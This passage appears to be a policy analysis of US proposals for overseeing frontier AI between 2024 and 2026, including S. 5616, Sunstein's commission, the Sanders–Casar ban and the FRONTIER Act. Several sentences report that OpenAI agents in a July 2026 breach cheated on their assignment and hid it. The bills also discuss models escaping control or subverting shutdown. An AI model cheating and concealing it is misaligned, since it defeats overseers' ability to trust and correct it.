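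By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Senator Maggie Hassan also sponsored, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department within 180 days. An under secretary with national security experience, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would lead the office. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The sponsors did not explain in the bill why they chose Commerce. Two of the eight agencies, NIST and the export control bureau, were already in the department, which may have been part of the appeal.

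The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. The office would design an evaluation, which FedScoop described as a take-home test, and developers would run it on their own models and submit the results. The test would compare a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat using the model with their ability to do so without any frontier model.

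The under secretary could then open a review, to be finished within 90 days, and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

S. 5616 would give the under secretary a veto, which is weaker than a licensing requirement. The Center for AI Policy's bill would keep a high-concern model off the market until a panel approved it. S. 5616 does not require the under secretary to review a model at all, and it does not expressly make the developer wait for an answer, though the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. So between April and December the senators had dropped both the licence and the option of a new agency.

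The office would also have monitored the supply of computing power. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners would have had to report any data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a centre would reach the bill's computing threshold for a frontier model in about 12 days.

All four of the office's stated purposes concern risk, oversight or compliance, and none mentions growth. But under the bill's opening section, the government was to address extreme risks while ensuring that American industry keeps its advantage over foreign adversaries. If the under secretary prohibited a company's model, the company could appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who is in charge of promoting American industry. The Secretary could "confirm or change the determination as the Secretary considers appropriate", and the bill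 set no safety test for that decision.

The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office, but it expired in committee. Romney had introduced it on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he retired.

### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Economists tend to suspect an ulterior motive when a chief executive asks the government to license his own industry, as Altman did. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition", without doubting Altman's sincerity about the risks.

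The reasoning starts from fixed costs. A safety review needs roughly the same tests, lawyers and auditors whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it costs a large company much less per customer. Delay also favors large companies, because an established developer can sell last year's model while it waits for a permit, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more and keeps some of them out. Lyons adds that developers who must satisfy the same licensing requirements will build more similar products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete.

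Details of the model bill add to this worry. Its panels could consider an applicant's reputation and resources, and Mowshowitz feared that officials might use this to shut out newcomers or companies that had annoyed the government. Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that industry fees fund 65% of the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which negotiates with drug companies over how to use the money.

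OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit well with the suspicion that Altman wanted licensing mainly as a barrier to rivals. If he had, OpenAI would probably have kept asking for it as competition grew, but it did the opposite. This is weak evidence, because the politics of AI regulation in Washington changed in those two years too. The incumbents also disagree with each other. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release.

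Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold confines it to a few very large developers. Cost estimates support this, at least for S. 5616. In late 2024 a leading Nvidia chip rented for about $2 an hour and in practice did about 4 × 10^14 training operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a $5 million review would add less than 4% to the cost of the training run. The imagined start-up's run, at 3 × 10^24 operations, would cost only about $4 million, so the same review would more than double its costs. The reply is therefore weaker for the Center for AI Policy's first bill, under which a high benchmark score could bring a cheap model into the permit system.

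Few companies were above the threshold. In 2024 the AI Now Institute complained that a threshold of 10^26 operations excluded every system then in use. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought only a few models had passed it, including some from OpenAI and xAI, though other major developers were likely to follow soon.

But the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that such models are not necessarily free of risk. Legislators could lower the threshold to cover them, but that would also cover more small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid this problem by regulating large developers as companies, whichever models they train. That would spare a start-up with one surprisingly capable model, but it would also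 leave the model outside the rules, as would the $1 billion exemption in the Center for AI Policy's second bill.

A threshold also does little to help a company trying to become the next frontier developer, since it has to exceed the threshold to compete. For a company that can afford a $140 million training run, the fee for a review matters less than the wait. S. 5616 stated that new rules should "not bar new entrants", but its 90-day limit on reviews was almost the only provision that would have helped them.

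## The 2026 proposals for a US commission or department for AI

Interest in a new AI agency faded after the 2024 bills failed. It revived in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration began holding back frontier models without a statute written for that purpose. In September alone, members of Congress and Cass Sunstein proposed a commission, a cabinet department and an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

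### The June restrictions

In June 2026, the administration restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which have advanced hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the result as de facto licensing.

The two companies were in different legal positions. Against Anthropic, the government seems to have relied on the export control order that made the company withdraw two models. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology and, in some cases, sharing it with foreigners inside the United States. A company that sells a chatbot to the public can't easily exclude every foreigner, so an export order can also work as a ban at home. OpenAI received only a request, which it could in principle have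 refused, though a company has good reason to agree when it knows the government is willing to issue orders.

Critics objected more to the procedure than to the concern behind it. The administration did not publish its criteria, so a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders could not tell whether both companies faced the same test. Export law is also poorly suited to the task because Congress wrote it mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, not to determine whether a model is safe for Americans to use. The failed 2024 bills, with their deadlines and appeals, would have given companies more protection.

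ARI wants the government to set binding standards, test models before release and follow a clearly defined procedure when it stops one. It would let Congress give this work to "one or more" federal agencies and does not ask for a new agency. That seems right, judging by the June events. They are a strong reason to have written rules, but Congress could write a standard, a deadline and a right of appeal for the Commerce Department. They are a weaker reason to take the work away from Commerce, which promotes the industry but in this case restricted it.

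### Khanna's call for an agency

Arguments for a regulator soon focused more on the models than on the government. In the July breach of Hugging Face, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were looking for the answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

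On 10 September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, Representative Khanna (2026) posted a five-point plan. He wanted:

- a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes"
- certification before release that a model can be contained, including a kill switch and a rule that the model may not rewrite itself without human permission
- liability for AI agents that act on the open internet, with compulsory insurance
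- criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification
- oversight hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers

Khanna's two comparisons lead to different designs. Unlike the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration has one administrator, belongs to the Transportation Department, and had a duty to promote its industry until Congress removed that duty in 1996. The certification idea is closer to aviation, where a manufacturer must show that a new aircraft type meets published standards before an airline can fly it.

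Khanna's certificate would cover the risk that people lose control of the model itself, whereas the review in the Romney bill covered weapons and cyberattacks. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so a regulator concerned with both risks would need both tests.

By the end of the month Khanna had turned to a ban. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. The ban's effect would depend largely on how it defines self-improvement. Developers already use their models to write code for training the next ones, and legislators would have to decide whether that counts.

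### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

The day after Khanna's post, Sunstein published 16 short notes on an AI Regulatory Commission, which he called "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He leans toward five members and a chair, like the NRC, rather than a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the leadership. He also sees a good argument for making the commission independent to reduce political pressure, though he says there are counterarguments.

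His wording is firmer on some powers than on others:

| Power or duty | Sunstein's view | Limits or details |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and find facts | Should have it | None given |
| Require regular disclosures and reports from AI companies | Should have it | "Appropriate safeguards and qualifications" |
| Impose civil penalties | Should have it | Court review |
| Write binding rules | Should have it | Ordinary rulemaking procedure and court review; might have to consider costs and benefits |
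| Issue emergency rules and orders | Should have it | Only for imminent or catastrophic threats; "probably" with court review |
| Coordinate with foreign regulators | Should have it | In consultation with officials such as the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative |
| Consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the White House budget director | Might have to | In certain cases |
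| Report on risks and dangers within 90 days of its creation | Might have to | Perhaps in classified and public versions |
| Take its funding from AI companies | Unclear | |
| License models or companies | Unclear | |

Licensing is the most important choice Sunstein leaves open. Without it, a company could release a model at any time unless the commission acted first. Ordinary rulemaking is slow for this purpose, because an agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them before a rule becomes binding. Agencies can already skip those steps for "good cause", but Sunstein would rather have Congress grant emergency authority explicitly. That makes sense, since a company facing a sudden order would otherwise immediately challenge the agency's claim of good cause in court.

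Sunstein does not propose a statutory purpose for the commission, so it is hard to say whether its mandate would be safety-only. He would have Congress spell out the requirement to weigh costs and benefits in only a sentence or two. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, where such weighing was a large part of the work. The consultation duties might also bring in commercial aims, because the commission would consult the US Trade Representative, who works to open foreign markets to American companies, on how it deals with regulators abroad. Being consulted is much less than having a veto, but it would let the Trade Representative argue for promoting American companies.

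He also does not say which models or companies the commission would cover. In the 2024 bills, that choice determined whether a start-up needed a permit or could ignore the regulator, so neither supporters nor opponents can yet say much about what the commission would cost.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. They argue that companies have failed to keep their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each said they would pause or stop development if the technology outpaced their safeguards, and Sanders's office says none has taken meaningful steps to act on this. ARI similarly complains that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years.

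The pause on advanced AI would begin immediately, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the Romney bill's. At the late-2024 chip rental prices used earlier, a training run of this size cost about $14 million, so the pause would reach well beyond the three or four richest companies. Stan reports that it would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

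After the pause, a developer would have to get through several stages:

1. The company obtains a charter from the department, which it needs to build or sell advanced AI at all.
2. It submits a plan before it starts to develop a system.
3. The department monitors the system throughout its life and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.
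4. The company gets final approval before it releases the system to the public.

The charter applies to the company, while the final approval applies to the system, so a company in good standing could still have a model refused. The third stage assumes that developers can remove a capability from a trained model. Current methods often only suppress the capability, and someone with access to the weights can sometimes restore it with a little further training.

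#### What counts as superintelligence

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so the definition matters more here than anywhere else in the bill. Sanders and Casar's first summary included any system that could match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that description. The bill text, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but it leaves open whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, and how anyone would count domains. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so judges would ultimately decide both questions. Courts also expect criminal laws to give fair warning of what is forbidden.

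A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so the department would need to look for earlier signs. The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

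Reports differ on what would happen to a model that showed one of these signs. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlights a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating in July had arguably deceived humans already, so an outright ban on systems that can deceive humans could reach models that people use today. If the signs only prompt closer monitoring, the department would have much more discretion.

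#### Penalties and purpose

People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a loose term for dissolving a company or shutting it out of business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

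The department's mandate looks safety-only. Its purpose is to protect the public from the dangers of AI, and all the tasks in the sponsors' summary serve that purpose. None concerns jobs, wages, competition or growth. Sanders has put his economic aims in other bills. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting data-centre construction until Congress passes a law that would also protect working families, privacy and civil rights.

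The word "dangers" could still be interpreted broadly. At the bill's launch, Sanders spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, but also of threats to democratic institutions and the financial system. A secretary could also take the word to include mass unemployment, unless the statute ruled that out.

#### The China objection and the bill's prospects

Opponents of sweeping limits argue that such limits would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on. The new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the US pause would start whether or not China agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to this. Sanders points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, but that treaty bound both countries, so it is a better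 precedent for a joint limit than for a pause by one side.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was needed. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

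### Merkley's comparison with drug approval

Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon made the simplest proposal. "You need the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs," he said on 16 September, referring to the Food and Drug Administration. He said experts at a recent briefing had recommended such an agency (Merison, 2026, *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety*). Since this was a remark and not a bill, the best way to judge it is to look at what the FDA does.

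A drug company has to tell the FDA about its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. The company then usually runs three rounds of trials, each larger than the last, and submits the results. FDA scientists decide whether the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. The burden of proof is on the company, which can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

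Parts of the FDA's drug approval process would work well for AI. A developer could release a model to a small group first and widen access as evidence came in, much as drug trials expand. But a drug treats a named disease, so reviewers can compare its benefits and side effects in patients with that disease. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, and its developer may update it every few weeks. An AI agency could drop the test of effectiveness and look only at harm, which would make its mandate closer to safety-only than the FDA's. Otherwise, it would have to find a way to add up the benefits of a product that people use for everything from homework to chemistry.

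The FDA is also not a standalone regulator. It belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary can overrule it. In 2011 the agency concluded that girls under 17 could safely buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered it to keep the prescription requirement for them. A federal judge reversed that order in 2013 and called it politically motivated. If Congress copied the FDA's structure, it would have to place the AI agency within a department, and the Commerce Department would be an obvious candidate.

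### Who decides, and who can overrule

| | Sunstein's commission | Sanders–Casar department | FDA-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A majority of five members | The secretary | Staff scientists, under a commissioner |
| Who can overrule | Courts; the president indirectly, by replacing members | The president; courts | The secretary of a parent department, if it has one; the president; courts |
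| If the regulator does nothing | The company may release its model, unless Congress adds licensing | The company may not build or release it | The company may not release it |

Suppose a company had a model like those the administration held back in June. Under Sunstein's plan without licensing, the company could release it unless three commissioners found an imminent or catastrophic threat and voted for an emergency order. The company could probably challenge the order in court, where the commission would have to give its reasons. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would need the secretary's approval, and a president who disagreed with a refusal could either press the secretary to change it or appoint a new secretary. At an FDA-style agency, career scientists would make the first decision. Political appointees could reverse it, but they would have to contradict a scientific finding,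 which is embarrassing if the finding is public.

One advantage of a commission is that its members can disagree on the record. Critics of the AEC's Detroit permit at least had an official on their side, the one commissioner who voted against it. But having several members did not keep the safety argument from being overruled when most of them wanted the same thing.

Commissions can also respond poorly to emergencies. After Three Mile Island, the presidential inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five-member commission with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission but in 1980 gave its chairman emergency powers over nuclear plants. Congress could similarly let the chair of an AI commission issue a short-term emergency order, which the full commission would have to confirm within a few days. This is compatible with Sunstein's notes and would address most of the concern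 about speed.

The bottom row of the table may matter most under a president who opposes regulation. Such a president could leave a commission's seats empty, and without a licensing rule, companies would carry on as before. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an empty department would keep the pause in force, so a president who wanted American companies to build faster models would have to staff the regulator first. The president could still appoint people who approve everything, but they would have to sign each approval, and if the bill also made them publish their reasons, courts and Congress could examine those reasons.

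## US bills that put oversight in an existing department

The main alternative to a new agency is a House bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to the Commerce Department. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill would put binding duties on developers, license private auditors to check the largest ones, and let the government stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American AI, would decide when to stop one.

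### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan published their first version, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as a discussion draft on 4 June. It ran to 269 pages and came days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards as well as safety.

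The draft would have given CAISI its own statute. According to the Institute for Law & AI, CAISI would have moved out of NIST and taken on a "quasi-regulatory role". It would have stayed in the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the Secretary. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan put its new budget at $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million (ABC News gives $10 million). CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal government pay scale allows.

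NIST mostly measures things and writes voluntary standards, so it is an odd place for a regulator. But moving CAISI out of NIST would not have removed the conflict that worries advocates of separation, because the director would still have depended on the Commerce Secretary for the job. CAISI would also have had mixed duties, writing voluntary guidelines to help the industry while licensing the auditors who checked it.

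The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, preferred to keep the office there. In late June it advanced another Obernolte bill to put the office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, and the committee's summary pairs security with "supporting continued innovation" (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee's preference may be partly about jurisdiction, since committees tend to favour agencies they already oversee.

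Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks reworking the Commerce parts of their draft, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. The July bill replaces CAISI as the administrator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, which is unusual for an under secretary. The bill sets no term of office and no limits on dismissal.

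The FRONTIER Act also does very little to set up the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill mentions the under secretary only in a definition. The bill authorises no money and no special hiring powers, and the only fees it allows would pay for a register of large developers. Still, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

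### Which developers it covers

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier above it in this table, and revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
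| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does; register with the under secretary; report regularly on risks from models it uses internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

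A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. So the bill covers both the weapons risks in the Romney bill and the loss of control that worried Khanna.

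The 72-hour rule would probably have applied to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, but it would not have made OpenAI notice any sooner, because the 72 hours begin only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the breach by seeking new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

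The upper tiers have a gap because they require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. With no release to report on, it would have to report little besides incidents.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model. By contrast, Chilson complained that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would make rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

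Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a new violation. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in.

In exchange, states would lose the power to impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says this is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have displaced a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. The July bill's limits on states have no expiry date. Trahan's office argued in June that joint enforcement with the states meant the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That is true of enforcement, but if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules, a state could not replace them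 with stricter ones.

### The licensed auditors

The auditors for very large developers are called independent verification organizations. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. It would then judge whether a company's safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The auditor would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven days to say whether the fix is adequate. By day 30 the under secretary would have the company's response and the auditor's opinion, and the company would be required to publish the audit report with sensitive material blacked out.

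If an auditor finds that a model's safeguards against bioweapons are too weak and rejects the company's proposed fix, the company must pass this opinion on, but the bill does not clearly require it to do anything else. The fines in this part of the bill apply to failing to hire an auditor, give it access or file reports, but not to leaving the weakness in place. The under secretary could write rules on when a company must correct a problem, and a company could be fined for breaking its own published safety plan. Otherwise, the government's next step would be an emergency order, which requires a much more immediate danger.

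Supporters prefer private auditors mainly for their flexibility. Trahan's office calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner column *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that no test can yet show a model is safe, so somebody has to develop the science quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is the best way to do this. It notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of auditors.

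The point about independence seems right, because each company would choose its own auditor, and an auditor with only a few possible clients has a strong reason not to upset one. The under secretary could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be unsafe, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. But the bill would protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to be the main thing keeping auditors strict.

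### How an emergency order would work

An auditor that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and has to consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. An order under the FRONTIER Act would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order that restricts or suspends the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
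2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the government has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer.
3. The Secretary decides within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order that gives written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

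The company could not go to court until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it, so the government could keep a model off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

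Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would make restrictions like those of June 2026 harder to repeat but would not rule them out, because an official relying on export control law could argue that the reason was foreign access to the technology, not an imminent catastrophe.

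Under the June draft, if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner column. The July bill gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary instead.

The bill regulates a decision to stop a model much more closely than a decision to leave it alone. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of every order within three days and publish final orders. But a Secretary who received an auditor's warning and did nothing would not have to reply, explain or tell Congress. Federal courts rarely force an agency to take enforcement action, and no other federal official could restrict the model on the same grounds. The president could order the Secretary to act, but might share the Secretary's view.

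A department that wants an industry to grow is more likely to fail to act than to stop too many models, so the most serious problem with putting the power in Commerce is that the Secretary has no duty to respond to referrals. Congress could largely fix this without a new agency by requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and send Congress a copy.

### Trahan's November revisions

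On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. This answers part of the complaint about the July bill, because the law would now create an office as well as a job title. Senators could also question the nominee about cases where safety and growth conflict. But an assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, and Senate confirmation does not stop a president from dismissing the official.

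Trahan (2026) set out the other main changes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Independent evaluators would have "embedded access" to the largest labs, and developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately.

That last power would cover cases that fall between a bad audit and an emergency. It would also make the choice of who runs the system more important. A Secretary facing an imminent catastrophe has little room to consider lost sales. It is harder to judge whether a company has done enough about a risk that may never materialise, and an official who is also responsible for promoting the industry could easily give the company the benefit of the doubt.

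### Energy, Homeland Security and a stronger CAISI

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, so a standalone agency could still come later.

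Representative Ted Lieu's emergency shutdown bill would turn to the Department of Homeland Security, which already houses the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would keep evaluations at CAISI and require them before release, but CAISI could not veto a release. A developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Much would then depend on developers' legal liability for severe harm, which the blueprint does not broadly waive.

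Senators were also discussing a frontier AI bill in September 2026. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

On the same day as Trahan's revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger protections. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised "strong government oversight" but did not name the agency that would provide it. Beyer said they were still taking advice on the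 text.

### Why use Commerce or Energy?

The sponsors have explained their choice of private auditors in more detail than their choice of the Commerce Department. Trahan's office named CAISI as the administrator in June without comparing it with a new agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closer to arguing directly for an existing department. It says the government is already testing frontier models, so giving CAISI the expertise and money to do this well is "a logical step forward". An existing department also has lawyers, secure buildings and a payroll system from the first day.

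This is a good argument for the June draft but a weaker one for the July bill, which would create a new office inside the department without CAISI's staff or a budget.

Obernolte doesn't seem to think that safety and promotion conflict. He told Ripon Advance that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If the bill has both aims, a department that already works on American leadership looks like a reasonable choice.

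Advocates of separation reply that the Energy Department promotes AI just as the Commerce Department does. It has offered federal land for AI data centres and leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Under S. 2938 it would both promote and regulate AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear energy.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have weapons scientists and classified facilities, so they are probably better placed than a new agency to test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear bomb. The scientists who run such tests have little to do with the department's data-centre plans. The conflict between those plans and the department's oversight role becomes more serious when a political appointee has to decide what to do about a bad result. Congress could therefore leave the testing in an existing department and give the decision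 to someone else.

Oversight could also go to a department with a smaller stake in the AI industry's growth. Homeland Security, which Lieu chose, buys AI but has no general duty to help the industry grow, so the objection to Commerce and Energy is much weaker there. CAISI's testers could move to Homeland Security. They would still answer to a cabinet secretary, but that is also true under the Sanders–Casar bill.

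### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce. In September, Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote, and Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills were further along, having cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

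Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in early January 2027, when all pending bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Trahan writes that the safety and transparency rules in the July bill once seemed the most that a Republican Congress would accept, and are now "table stakes". She will probably ask for more in her next version. It will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so she has good reason to keep the support of Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors. She announced the November revisions in her own name.

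## The proposal for an industry-funded standards body

The FRONTIER Act would use private auditors, but the Commerce Secretary would hold the power to stop a model. A rival plan would give most of the work, and eventually the pass-or-fail decision, to a private body funded by AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in July 2026, and within days Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Both versions are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

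### How FINRA works

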